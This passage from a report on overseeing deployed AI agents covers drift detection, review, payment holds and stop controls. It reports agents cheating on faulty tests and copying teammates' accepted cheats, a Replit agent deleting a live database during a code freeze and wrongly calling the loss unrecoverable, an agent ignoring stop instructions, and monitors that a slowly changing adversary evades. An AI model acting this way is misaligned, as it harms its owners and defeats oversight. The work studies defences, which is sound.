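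Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

A company using Sonnet 4 that August would have seen the same model name in its audit trail all month. Its risk also depended on where it bought the model. The routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service at its peak, and less than 0.0004% of requests through Google's.

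### Later cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in its products, none of which affected customers who used its API directly. One change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten waits. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after users objected. Another, on 16 April, told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from this instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

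The change of 26 March is the most relevant to background agents. Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with a shrinking record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. An agent that resumes the same session a few times a day would trigger the bug almost every time, while a programmer who works without long breaks would rarely trigger it.

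OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported no single large cause. The team removed some older hardware that gave slightly worse results, and found a bug that could make answers switch language in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also performed worse the more often it had to summarise a long conversation, and more sessions needed such summaries. Users were also connecting more tools.

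OpenAI's investigation missed at least one problem, according to the developer who reported it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traces a regression to a release on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. By this account, the regression lasted until johnzfitch reported the cause, with benchmarks, on 8 January 2026.

Both companies responded by having more of their staff use the same version as customers. Both also relied heavily on user reports. Users report fewer problems with a background agent because fewer people read its work, so its owner may have to find the evidence in the records. One Claude Code customer, Stella Laurenzo, tried this with logs of 234,760 tool calls, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's account came on 4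 March.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change because of what other agents have done. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission marked "accepted" or "rejected".

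The table shows results from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

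Agents could also start cheating without an example. In the first round of the team experiments, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

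In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

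The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. This is mildly reassuring about agents that start a new session for each run.

The experiments are large and their comparisons are clean, but they cover a narrow situation. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed greatly, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

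At the invoice company, the shared record would be the ledger. If a second agent looks up old bookings to see how to handle a bill, it may find one that the first agent split in two to stay under the payment limit. Marking that booking as wrong might not stop the second agent from copying it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record works better.

### How much do long-running agents drift?

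Researchers have rarely studied how agents behave over long periods. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on testing agents and found that only 14 were mainly about behaviour over time.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested each of three models on 30 conversations of 100 turns. The models had to keep track of something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in a warehouse, and the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. With the whole conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When a separate program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

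The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer models. The invoice agent also avoids much of the problem by starting a new session for each bill. It should still read balances from the ledger rather than from its own notes.

Other recent results are weaker. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted from their usual manner during long coding sessions, but its main comparison is based on one session. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a drifting prompt above a normal one 92% of the time, on 100 prompts that its developers wrote by hand. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success from a simulation, not from observations of working agents. The invoice company can't use these figures to predict how much its own agent will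 drift, so it has to measure that agent.

### Choosing a measure and a baseline

Counting errors is a slow way to detect drift. With 100 random checks a day and a 70% chance of recognising a fault, the clerk finds only about one error every 14 working days, so it could take months to be sure that the error rate had doubled.

A better measure is a frequent event that software can count without judging whether the work is right. Suppose the agent normally refers 10 of its 200 daily invoices to a person because it is unsure. The company can count these referrals every evening. It could also track how many invoices go to each account code, or how often the agent opens the purchase order before booking an invoice. This last count would help the company notice that the agent had begun to take shortcuts while its bookings were still correct.

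The baseline is the level the company treats as normal. It should come from a period, perhaps a month, in which the clerk also checked a sample of the work. Otherwise, the company might take a bad month as its standard.

The company also needs to know how much the measure varies when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports this kind of variation in models' output, with the share of unique answers ranging from 9% to 100%, depending partly on a setting that controls randomness. An alarm that went off whenever the agent worded a report differently would therefore be useless. Decisions, such as which account the agent chose or whether it asked for help, are easier to compare.

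### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose the agent slips from 10 referrals a day to 4. Four referrals could also turn up on an ordinary day, so several low counts in a row are stronger evidence of drift than one. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the daily shortfalls and signals drift when the total is too large to be chance.

The company chooses three numbers. The baseline is 10 referrals a day. The allowance is 3, half of the six-referral drop that the company wants to catch, and it keeps small dips from adding up. The alarm level is 12. Each evening, the software calculates a new total:

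S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + 10 − x(t) − 3)

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of referrals on day *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the running total. A day with fewer than seven referrals raises the total, and a day with more than seven lowers it. The total never drops below zero, so a long run of good days can't cancel out a later problem.

In this example, the agent's behaviour changes on day 5:

| Day | Referrals | Added to the total | Running total |
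|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | +4 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | +3 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | +1 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | +5 | 15 (alarm) |

At an average of four referrals a day, the total grows by three a day, so the alarm usually comes after four or five days.

A simple daily limit would take much longer to detect the drop. Companies often set such limits at three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation measures how much a count normally varies. If each of the 200 invoices has an independent 5% chance of referral, the standard deviation is about 3.1, and the lower limit is 10 − 3 × 3.1, or just under one. Only a day with no referrals would set off the alarm. At the new rate of 2%, the probability of such a day is 0.98^200, or 1.8%, so the average wait is about 57 working days, nearly three months. By then,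 the agent would have handled about 340 invoices that it would once have referred, compared with about 27 using the cumulative sum.

In theory, this chart would raise a false alarm less than once a century. The company could lower the alarm level to 6 and catch the slip in two or three days, but it would then get a false alarm about every two years. Real referrals vary more than these estimates assume. Four referrals would be normal on a quiet day with 80 invoices, so the software should replace the fixed 10 with 5% of that day's invoices and scale the allowance the same way.

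The chart is much slower to detect smaller changes. If referrals fell only to eight a day, the total would tend to return to zero, and the alarm could take many months. A second chart with a smaller allowance would detect such a fall sooner. The company also needs a chart that detects increases by adding *x*(*t*) − 10 − 3 each day, because a sudden rise in referrals might mean that a supplier has changed its invoice format.

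A fall in referrals is especially easy to miss because an agent looks more reliable when it asks fewer questions. The clerk gets six fewer questions a day, and bills close sooner, so nobody has a reason to complain. A manager might even report the change as a success.

A fall in referrals might be an improvement if the agent has learned something useful about the suppliers, but the chart shows only that its behaviour has changed. After an alarm, the clerk can use the audit trail to find recent invoices of the kind the agent used to refer, such as those with two matching purchase orders, and check what it did with them. Reading 27 invoices at five minutes each takes a little over two hours.

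### Repeating the same test tasks

The chart can't show whether the agent has changed or the work it receives has. To find out, the company can give the agent the same test tasks every night. It might set aside 100 old invoices with known answers and have the agent process them in a copy of the company's systems that isn't connected to the bank.

The tests should include difficult invoices. If the agent gets one ordinary invoice in a hundred wrong, it will make about one mistake in a nightly test of a hundred, and doubling its error rate would add only one more. A decline is easier to detect on a set where the agent normally scores 80%.

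Small declines still take many tests to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in score from 80% to 77% in a single comparison, a company would need about 2,900 separate tasks for each version. This helps explain how a harmful change can pass a provider's tests. Jarmak points out that comparing results task by task reduces the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are hard for every version and add noise to a comparison of averages. The company can also feed each night's score into its own cumulative-sum chart, so that small declines add up.

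The test agent has to work under the same conditions as the real one. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. For the invoice agent, this means using the same provider account, settings and current memory, then discarding anything the test adds to that memory. Vaid's results suggest also including other agents' records, because a model that cheated 7% of the time would have looked fairly safe if tested only alone.

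### Comparing with a frozen earlier version

The company can also keep an old copy of the agent, with its original instructions, memory and model version, and give it the same new invoices as the current one. The old copy can propose actions but not carry them out. The clerk then reads only the invoices on which the two disagree.

Two copies of the same version will sometimes choose differently, so the company should first run the old version twice on the same invoices. If those two runs disagree on 2% of invoices, and the old and current versions disagree on 7%, the agent has probably changed.

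The direction of the disagreements matters too. In another experiment, Şenol gave three models maths problems one piece at a time, with and without their own earlier replies in view. In 34 cases, a model solved the problem only without its earlier replies, and in five cases only with them. This imbalance is strong evidence that seeing their earlier replies hurt the models' performance.

A frozen version is frozen only in the parts that the company controls. Anthropic's 2025 faults were on its servers, so an old and a current agent using the same model could both have got worse together. Stored results from earlier test nights would still have given the company something to compare with. The three methods therefore cover different sources of drift:

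| Source of change | Chart of live work | Fixed test tasks | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on the provider's servers | Yes | Yes | No, if both versions use those servers |
| Agent's memory | Yes | Yes, if the tests use current memory | Yes |
| Tools or data formats | Yes | Only if the tests use the live tools | No, if both versions use the same tools |
| Workload | Yes | No | Usually not |
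| Other agents | Yes | Only if the tests include their records | Yes, if the old version can't read those records |

"Yes" means the method can reveal the change if it is large enough and affects what the company measures. The differences help diagnose the cause. If referrals fall but test scores hold steady, the company should look first at its mix of invoices.

### When an expected signal does not arrive

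These methods need records to compare, and an agent that has stopped working may not produce any. A missing-run check can detect this. The agent's software sends a short message to a separate program at the end of each run, and the program raises an alarm if an expected message doesn't arrive. For example, if the Friday payments should finish by 3:30 and no message has come by then, the program alerts the clerk.

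The signal should come after the result that matters, such as the bank's confirmation. A signal sent at the start of a run would still arrive if the agent failed on its first action. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for over half an hour, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). If an invoice run needs ten requests and stops at the first failure, only about 35% of runs would finish at that rate (0.9 to the power of 10). Software usually retries failed requests, but the retries can run out.

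Invoices have no fixed schedule, so the company has to decide how long a gap is suspicious. If 200 invoices arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, about six come in every fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes with none would happen by chance roughly every 16 working days, but half an hour with none would almost never happen. Real invoices come in bursts, so the limit should be longer at lunchtime and in the evening. The company could instead email itself a harmless test invoice every hour and check that it reaches a test ledger, which would also reveal a broken inbox on a day with few real invoices.

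The checking program should run on different servers from the agent, because an outage that stopped both would produce no alarm. The program can also break without anyone noticing, so the company can test it each month by withholding one signal and seeing whether the alert arrives.

### Slow changes and moving baselines

Companies often update a baseline automatically, for example by using the average of the last 20 working days. This prevents repeated alarms after a harmless change, but it can hide a harmful one. Suppose referrals fall steadily from 10 to 4 over 60 working days. The moving average stays only about one referral above the current rate, well within the allowance of 3, so the chart will probably never raise an alarm. With a fixed baseline of 10, it would raise one by about day 45.

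Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same conflict in simulations and supported part of it with a proof. Monitors with fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while those with moving baselines miss an adversary that changes slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off. The invoice company can at least keep the baseline fixed until a person has examined and accepted the change, and record who accepted it. That person may still accept a bad change.

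### Measures that stay flat while quality falls

In Şenol's long conversations, accuracy collapsed while measures of reasoning quality showed little sign of trouble. Logical coherence, which measures whether each step of the model's reasoning contradicts the one before, fell far less than accuracy. The similarity of the reasoning across several answers to the same question rose. A model that has the wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently and produce the same wrong answer every time.

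Şenol also applied the cumulative sum and four other detectors to these measures. None gave a reliable early warning across models, and a single 100-turn conversation was too short to reveal any but very large drops. A detector can't catch a decline if the measure it tracks doesn't change when the work gets worse.

Referrals have this weakness too. The agent could keep asking about ten bills a day but start asking about the wrong ones, and the chart would stay flat. The company would need the clerk's random checks to find out. Jarmak also warns that a substitute measure can keep rising after real quality has peaked. This is a particular danger if the company rewards a low number of referrals or adjusts the agent to reduce them.

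### When the judge changes

A company might have another model grade the agent's work every day and chart the grades. But the grading model can change for the same reasons as the agent. If its provider makes it stricter, the share of bookings it passes might fall from 95% to 90% even though the agent works as well as before. If it becomes more lenient while the agent gets worse, the two changes can cancel out, and the chart may not show the decline.

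The size of the drift measured in *ContextEcho* depended on which model judged it. This is a difference between judges rather than a change in one judge over time, but a provider that replaces the model behind a grading service has in effect switched judges.

Agreement between two judges is not enough to validate them. In an example from Jarmak, two judges agree on 90% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, because both pass nearly everything.

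The company can check its judge by having it grade the same set of old bookings every week. People have already graded this set, which includes plenty of faulty bookings. If the judge's grades change, the company has to regrade the baseline period with the changed judge before comparing the agent's new scores with the old ones.

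## Deciding what to show, when to stop and how to undo

If a drift chart raises an alarm on Tuesday but the clerk doesn't open it until Friday, the agent has three more days to repeat the fault. The company has to decide what the clerk sees and when, and how to take back what the agent has already done. A rough estimate helps to compare the options:

expected loss per day = *F* × *H* × *D* + *U*

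Here *F* is the number of faulty actions per day, *H* is the harm each one does each day until it is corrected, *D* is the average detection delay in days, and *U* is the average daily harm that nobody can undo. *F* × *D* is the number of uncorrected faults at any time, so two faults a day that each last ten days leave about 20 uncorrected.

### What three arrangements cost

One in ten of the invoice agent's actions is a payment. If faults are spread evenly, the agent makes one wrong payment a week (0.2 a day) and 1.8 other faults a day, which the company can correct. Suppose each correctable fault costs $10 for every working day it goes uncorrected, through late fees, suppliers' queries and reports based on wrong figures. A wrong payment loses the company $500 on average once the money has left the bank.

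Suppose also that the month-end close finds every remaining fault. Without any earlier review, faults stand for ten working days on average.

The company could send the clerk a daily digest of the 42 alerts its detector raises at the low threshold. The detector flags 95% of faults and the clerk recognises 70% of those, so together they find about two thirds of all faults. With a weekly review, the clerk would read the same alerts on Friday. If the company required approval only for payments, the clerk would answer 200 prompts a day, and faults outside payments would wait until the close.

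| Arrangement | Clerk's minutes per day | Average delay for correctable faults | Loss from correctable faults | Loss from wrong payments | Total loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review before the close | 0 | 10 days | $180 | $100 | $280 |
| Daily digest | 21 | 3.7 days | $66 | $100 | $166 |
| Weekly review | 21 (105 each Friday) | 5 days | $90 | $100 | $190 |
| Approval of payments only | 100 | 10 days | $180 | $30 | $210 |
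| Daily digest and a one-day hold on payments | 21 | 3.7 days | $66 | $34 | $100 |

The weekly review saves no time, because the clerk still reads every alert. It puts the week's repeated errors side by side, but a clerk reading 210 alerts in one sitting may recognise fewer than 70% of the real ones.

Most of the digest's 3.7-day average delay comes from faults that the detector or the clerk misses, which go uncorrected until the close. Reading the digest twice a day would shorten the average delay by less than a fifth of a day, so the company would gain more from a better detector.

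Approving payments takes nearly five times as long as the digest and protects only the payments. The table also assumes that the clerk catches 70% of wrong payments at the prompt. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the total loss would be $266 a day.

The ranking depends on how much a wrong payment costs. If the clerk's time costs $30 an hour, approval is cheaper than the digest without a hold when the average wrong payment loses more than about $1,100. At the testers' catch rate, that threshold rises to about $5,600.

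Delay costs even more when the agent drifts. If it starts to misfile ten delivery charges a day, each day's errors add to the continuing harm from earlier ones. The total loss is roughly *F* × *H* × *D*² ÷ 2. At $10 per entry per day, the company loses about $1,250 if it notices after five days and about $20,000 after twenty.

### Ways to show the work

LangChain's three message patterns, notifications, questions and reviews, differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. Chase illustrates them with an email assistant that notifies the user of a document that needs a signature the agent can't provide, asks whether the user wants to attend a conference, and submits an outgoing email for review. The user can approve the email, edit it or tell the agent how to change it. If the user ignores the notification, the document stays unsigned and the agent carries on. If the user ignores a question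 or review, the agent can't continue that piece of work.

LangChain's software saves the agent's state after each action, so a run can pause and later continue from the same point. But the facts may change during the pause. If the agent proposes a payment on Monday and the clerk approves it on Thursday, the software should check that the bill is still unpaid before paying it.

LangChain's separate screen for these messages originally sorted them only by time, so a question about a $10,000 payment could appear among forty about account codes. Chase planned to add sorting by priority. Each question should also include its deadline and what the agent will do if no one answers.

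A digest suits work that can wait until evening. The company's software should build it from the ledger and the bank's records, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. The digest could list the next outgoing payments, earliest first, then the day's blocked actions and unfinished invoices. It should arrive even when there is nothing to report, so that a missing digest is a warning.

A status display can be read at a glance, like the Dangling String at PARC. The display might show when the last run finished, how many invoices are waiting and how much money is due to be paid out, each beside the usual figure for that hour.

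The agent can also stop to ask questions. Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped during interactive sessions. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it requested approval before acting. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

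Answering these questions takes time too. If the invoice agent refers ten invoices a day to the clerk and each takes five minutes, the clerk spends 50 minutes on them, more than twice as long as on the digest.

### What current products do without asking

OpenAI lets a Dot's owner set many of the limits on what it does. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists approvals among the controls.

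According to Riley, a Dot with no task looks for ways to help, but it has only read-only access to the owner's apps while it does so. The automated check covers actions that could touch the owner's accounts or share information, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the Dot. The Dot sends its owner progress updates and questions.

Some actions also need the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need approval too, according to Ortiz. Riley reports that when one early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, the Dot prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

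A company may have Dots that its finance department never chose, because OpenAI turns them on by default for enterprise customers unless an administrator opts out. Ortiz gave the start date as 13 January, but OpenAI's help page lists 18 November 2026. Each member of a workspace can create a Dot.

Anthropic's guide is for developers, who have to draw these boundaries in their own products. They can set a permission or leave the model to decide when to check in. A permission works the same way whichever model runs the agent. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one may check in at different points, so developers shouldn't rely on the model's judgment to protect payments.

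According to Carson's *How to use Google Gemini to automate tasks* (2026), Google's Gemini Spark can perform tasks on the user's behalf. That could mean drafting a reply or sending one, and users need to know which before connecting an account. They can test any such agent by asking it to email a second address of their own and seeing whether it asks before sending, reports afterwards or does neither.

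Controls also have to work reliably. Shipper (2026) tested a Dot for a few days before its launch and reports in *Vibe Check* that it had frequent problems with permissions and dropped messages. The Dot was filtering Shipper's email and Slack messages, and it warned Shipper that a new flight would clash with a meeting request Shipper hadn't read. But someone who relies on such a filter can't tell whether a message was lost or none arrived. Shipper expected OpenAI to fix many of the problems within a week or two.

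A Dot's unprompted notifications won over Ortiz, a longtime sceptic of agents. Neither reviewer counted what the Dots had failed to mention; doing so would have meant going through the same messages by hand.

### Making actions reversible

The one-day hold in the table cuts the loss from wrong payments by two thirds without taking any more of the clerk's time. The agent schedules the payment and the bank waits until the next day to send it, so the clerk reads the evening's alerts before the money leaves the account. The hold should count only working hours, because a payment scheduled on Friday evening could otherwise leave on Saturday, before anyone has read the digest.

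A draft has no time limit. The agent writes the email or fills in the payment form, and nothing happens until a person sends it. When nobody is looking, this is safer than a hold, but work piles up. A clerk who sends forty drafts a day may also stop reading them.

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. If the agent damages the ledger at ten in the morning, the company can restore last night's copy, but it will also lose the morning's correct entries. It could instead use the audit trail to restore only the records the agent changed.

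Restoring a snapshot of the ledger can create a new fault, because the bank's records don't change with it. A bill the agent paid after the snapshot will look unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. To prevent this, each payment can carry a unique reference based on the invoice, and the bank or the payment software can refuse a reference it has already processed.

When the company can't reverse an action, it can sometimes take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. For a wrong booking, the clerk adds an opposite entry and then the correct one. If a run has booked a bill, reduced a budget and scheduled a payment, the software should undo those steps in reverse order, starting with the payment. Some compensating actions are only requests, such as asking a bank to return money that the recipient may already have withdrawn.

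| Action | Protection before it takes effect | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Booking to a wrong account | Seldom worth a delay | Correct it before the accounts close |
| Deletion of a ledger record | Keep deleted records for 30 days | Restore a snapshot |
| Payment | One-day hold | Ask for the money back, which may fail |
| Email to a supplier | Draft | Send a correction, perhaps too late |
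| Disclosure of a supplier's bank details | Draft, or a ban on unknown recipients | Warn the supplier |

A disclosure cannot be undone, because nobody can make a stranger forget an account number. The same is true of money that a fraudster has withdrawn and decisions that other people have made based on a wrong figure. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface appeared irreversible. But about half of those actions were in software engineering, and an agent that pays bills is likely to have a higher share of irreversible actions.

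### Stop controls that reach the queue

Suppose the clerk presses "stop" at three o'clock because the agent is sending Harlow Freight's money to the wrong account. One run is in progress and 40 invoices are waiting in the event inbox. A timer will start another batch of payments in the morning, and the bank is holding 25 payments until noon. If the button ends only the current run, the agent will start on the next invoice moments later.

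The button should also stop the inbox from starting new runs, switch off the timers and suspend the agent's bank login. Even then, the bank may send the 25 payments it has already accepted. The software should list them so that the clerk can cancel the doubtful ones before noon.

Telling the agent to stop is weaker than any of these measures, because the model has to read the message and comply. An agent can keep acting after being told to stop, which OpenAI gives as an example of departing from the user's intent during a task. The owner of a Dot should test whether stopping a task in the activity view also cancels actions the Dot has already passed to another service.

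Stopping an agent can leave work half done. The agent may have booked a bill without scheduling its payment, or scheduled the payment without recording it. Before a run resumes, the software should check the ledger and the bank to see which steps took effect.

Stopping the agent also means that staff have to enter the day's invoices by hand, which is nearly seventeen hours of work, so a manager may hesitate to do it over one odd payment. A separate control for payments would let the company freeze them at once while the agent continues booking bills.

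### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's public account, the agent admitted the deletion when questioned and said that a rollback could not recover the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit then announced that it would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had trusted the agent's advice, so an owner should practise restoring data before an emergency.

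The inbox deletion in Yan's paper happened in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The inbox belonged to the AI safety researcher Summer Yue, who saw the deletions as they happened but wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, her instruction to confirm before acting had worked on a small test inbox, but the agent lost it when the software shortened the long transcript of its work on the real inbox. The detection delay was very short, but the deletions continued until she reached the computer. The *D* in the loss estimate should therefore include the time it takes to stop the agent and repair the fault.

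In the third incident, by johnzfitch's account, 99 days passed between the October 2025 release that made Codex work worse and the report that explained the cause to OpenAI. A software fix could improve later sessions, but users would have had to find and redo any earlier work the fault had spoiled. These users were programmers who could see the agent's output every day. In that time, an invoice agent with a similar fault would have gone through at least three month-end closes, and the clerk would have had to know what to look for.

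### Does friction protect people or drive them away?

The Replit and OpenClaw incidents are good reasons for deliberate friction, meaning steps that slow an agent down or make a person confirm its actions. Chase argues that without such steps, an owner would have to "trust the agent immensely" before letting it update a database or email an important client. Requiring approval lowers the stakes, so a company can start using an agent before trusting it that much. In Yan's experiment, people who judged actions one at a time blocked about 60% of those that overstepped, so approval can stop many such actions when prompts are few and clear.

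The argument against friction is that people avoid it, and in doing so lose more protection than it gave them. Trębacz and colleagues describe this happening with Codex, where routine network calls and simple scripts had to wait for approval. Some users switched to full access, which removed the sandbox as well as the prompts. One settings file allowed the agent to start, without approval, another copy of Codex that had its checks turned off.

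In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak similarly write about Cursor, another coding tool, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Long tasks make this worse. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

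OpenAI and Cursor both offer automated reviewers as the answer, so they have an interest in this argument, but the users' own settings support it. With OpenAI's reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

A safeguard's overall protection is the share of bad actions it catches multiplied by the share of users who keep it on. If strict prompts catch 70% of bad actions but a quarter of users switch them off, they stop about 53% overall. A lighter check that catches 60% but stays on for 95% of users would stop 57%. The gap would be wider if the users who switched off the strict prompts also gave their agents the riskiest work.

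This is an argument against frequent prompts more than against friction in general. A one-day hold slows every payment, but the clerk doesn't have to click anything. People may still try to get around it when a supplier demands money today, and fraudsters often claim to be in a hurry. The company could require the finance director to approve any payment that skips the hold, and count those payments. If the count rises, the hold is too long or someone is abusing the exception.

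It also matters who can remove the safeguard. The developers in OpenAI's data could change their own settings, but the clerk can't change a limit that the finance director has told the bank to enforce.

The company can require more work from the clerk where prompts are rare. Phoning suppliers about the eight or so bank account changes each month might take 40 minutes. After each call, the clerk could type the last four digits of the account number the supplier read out, instead of clicking "approve". The software would reject the change if those digits didn't match the change request. It should hide the digits in the request until the clerk has typed an answer, because a clerk who skipped the call could otherwise copy them.
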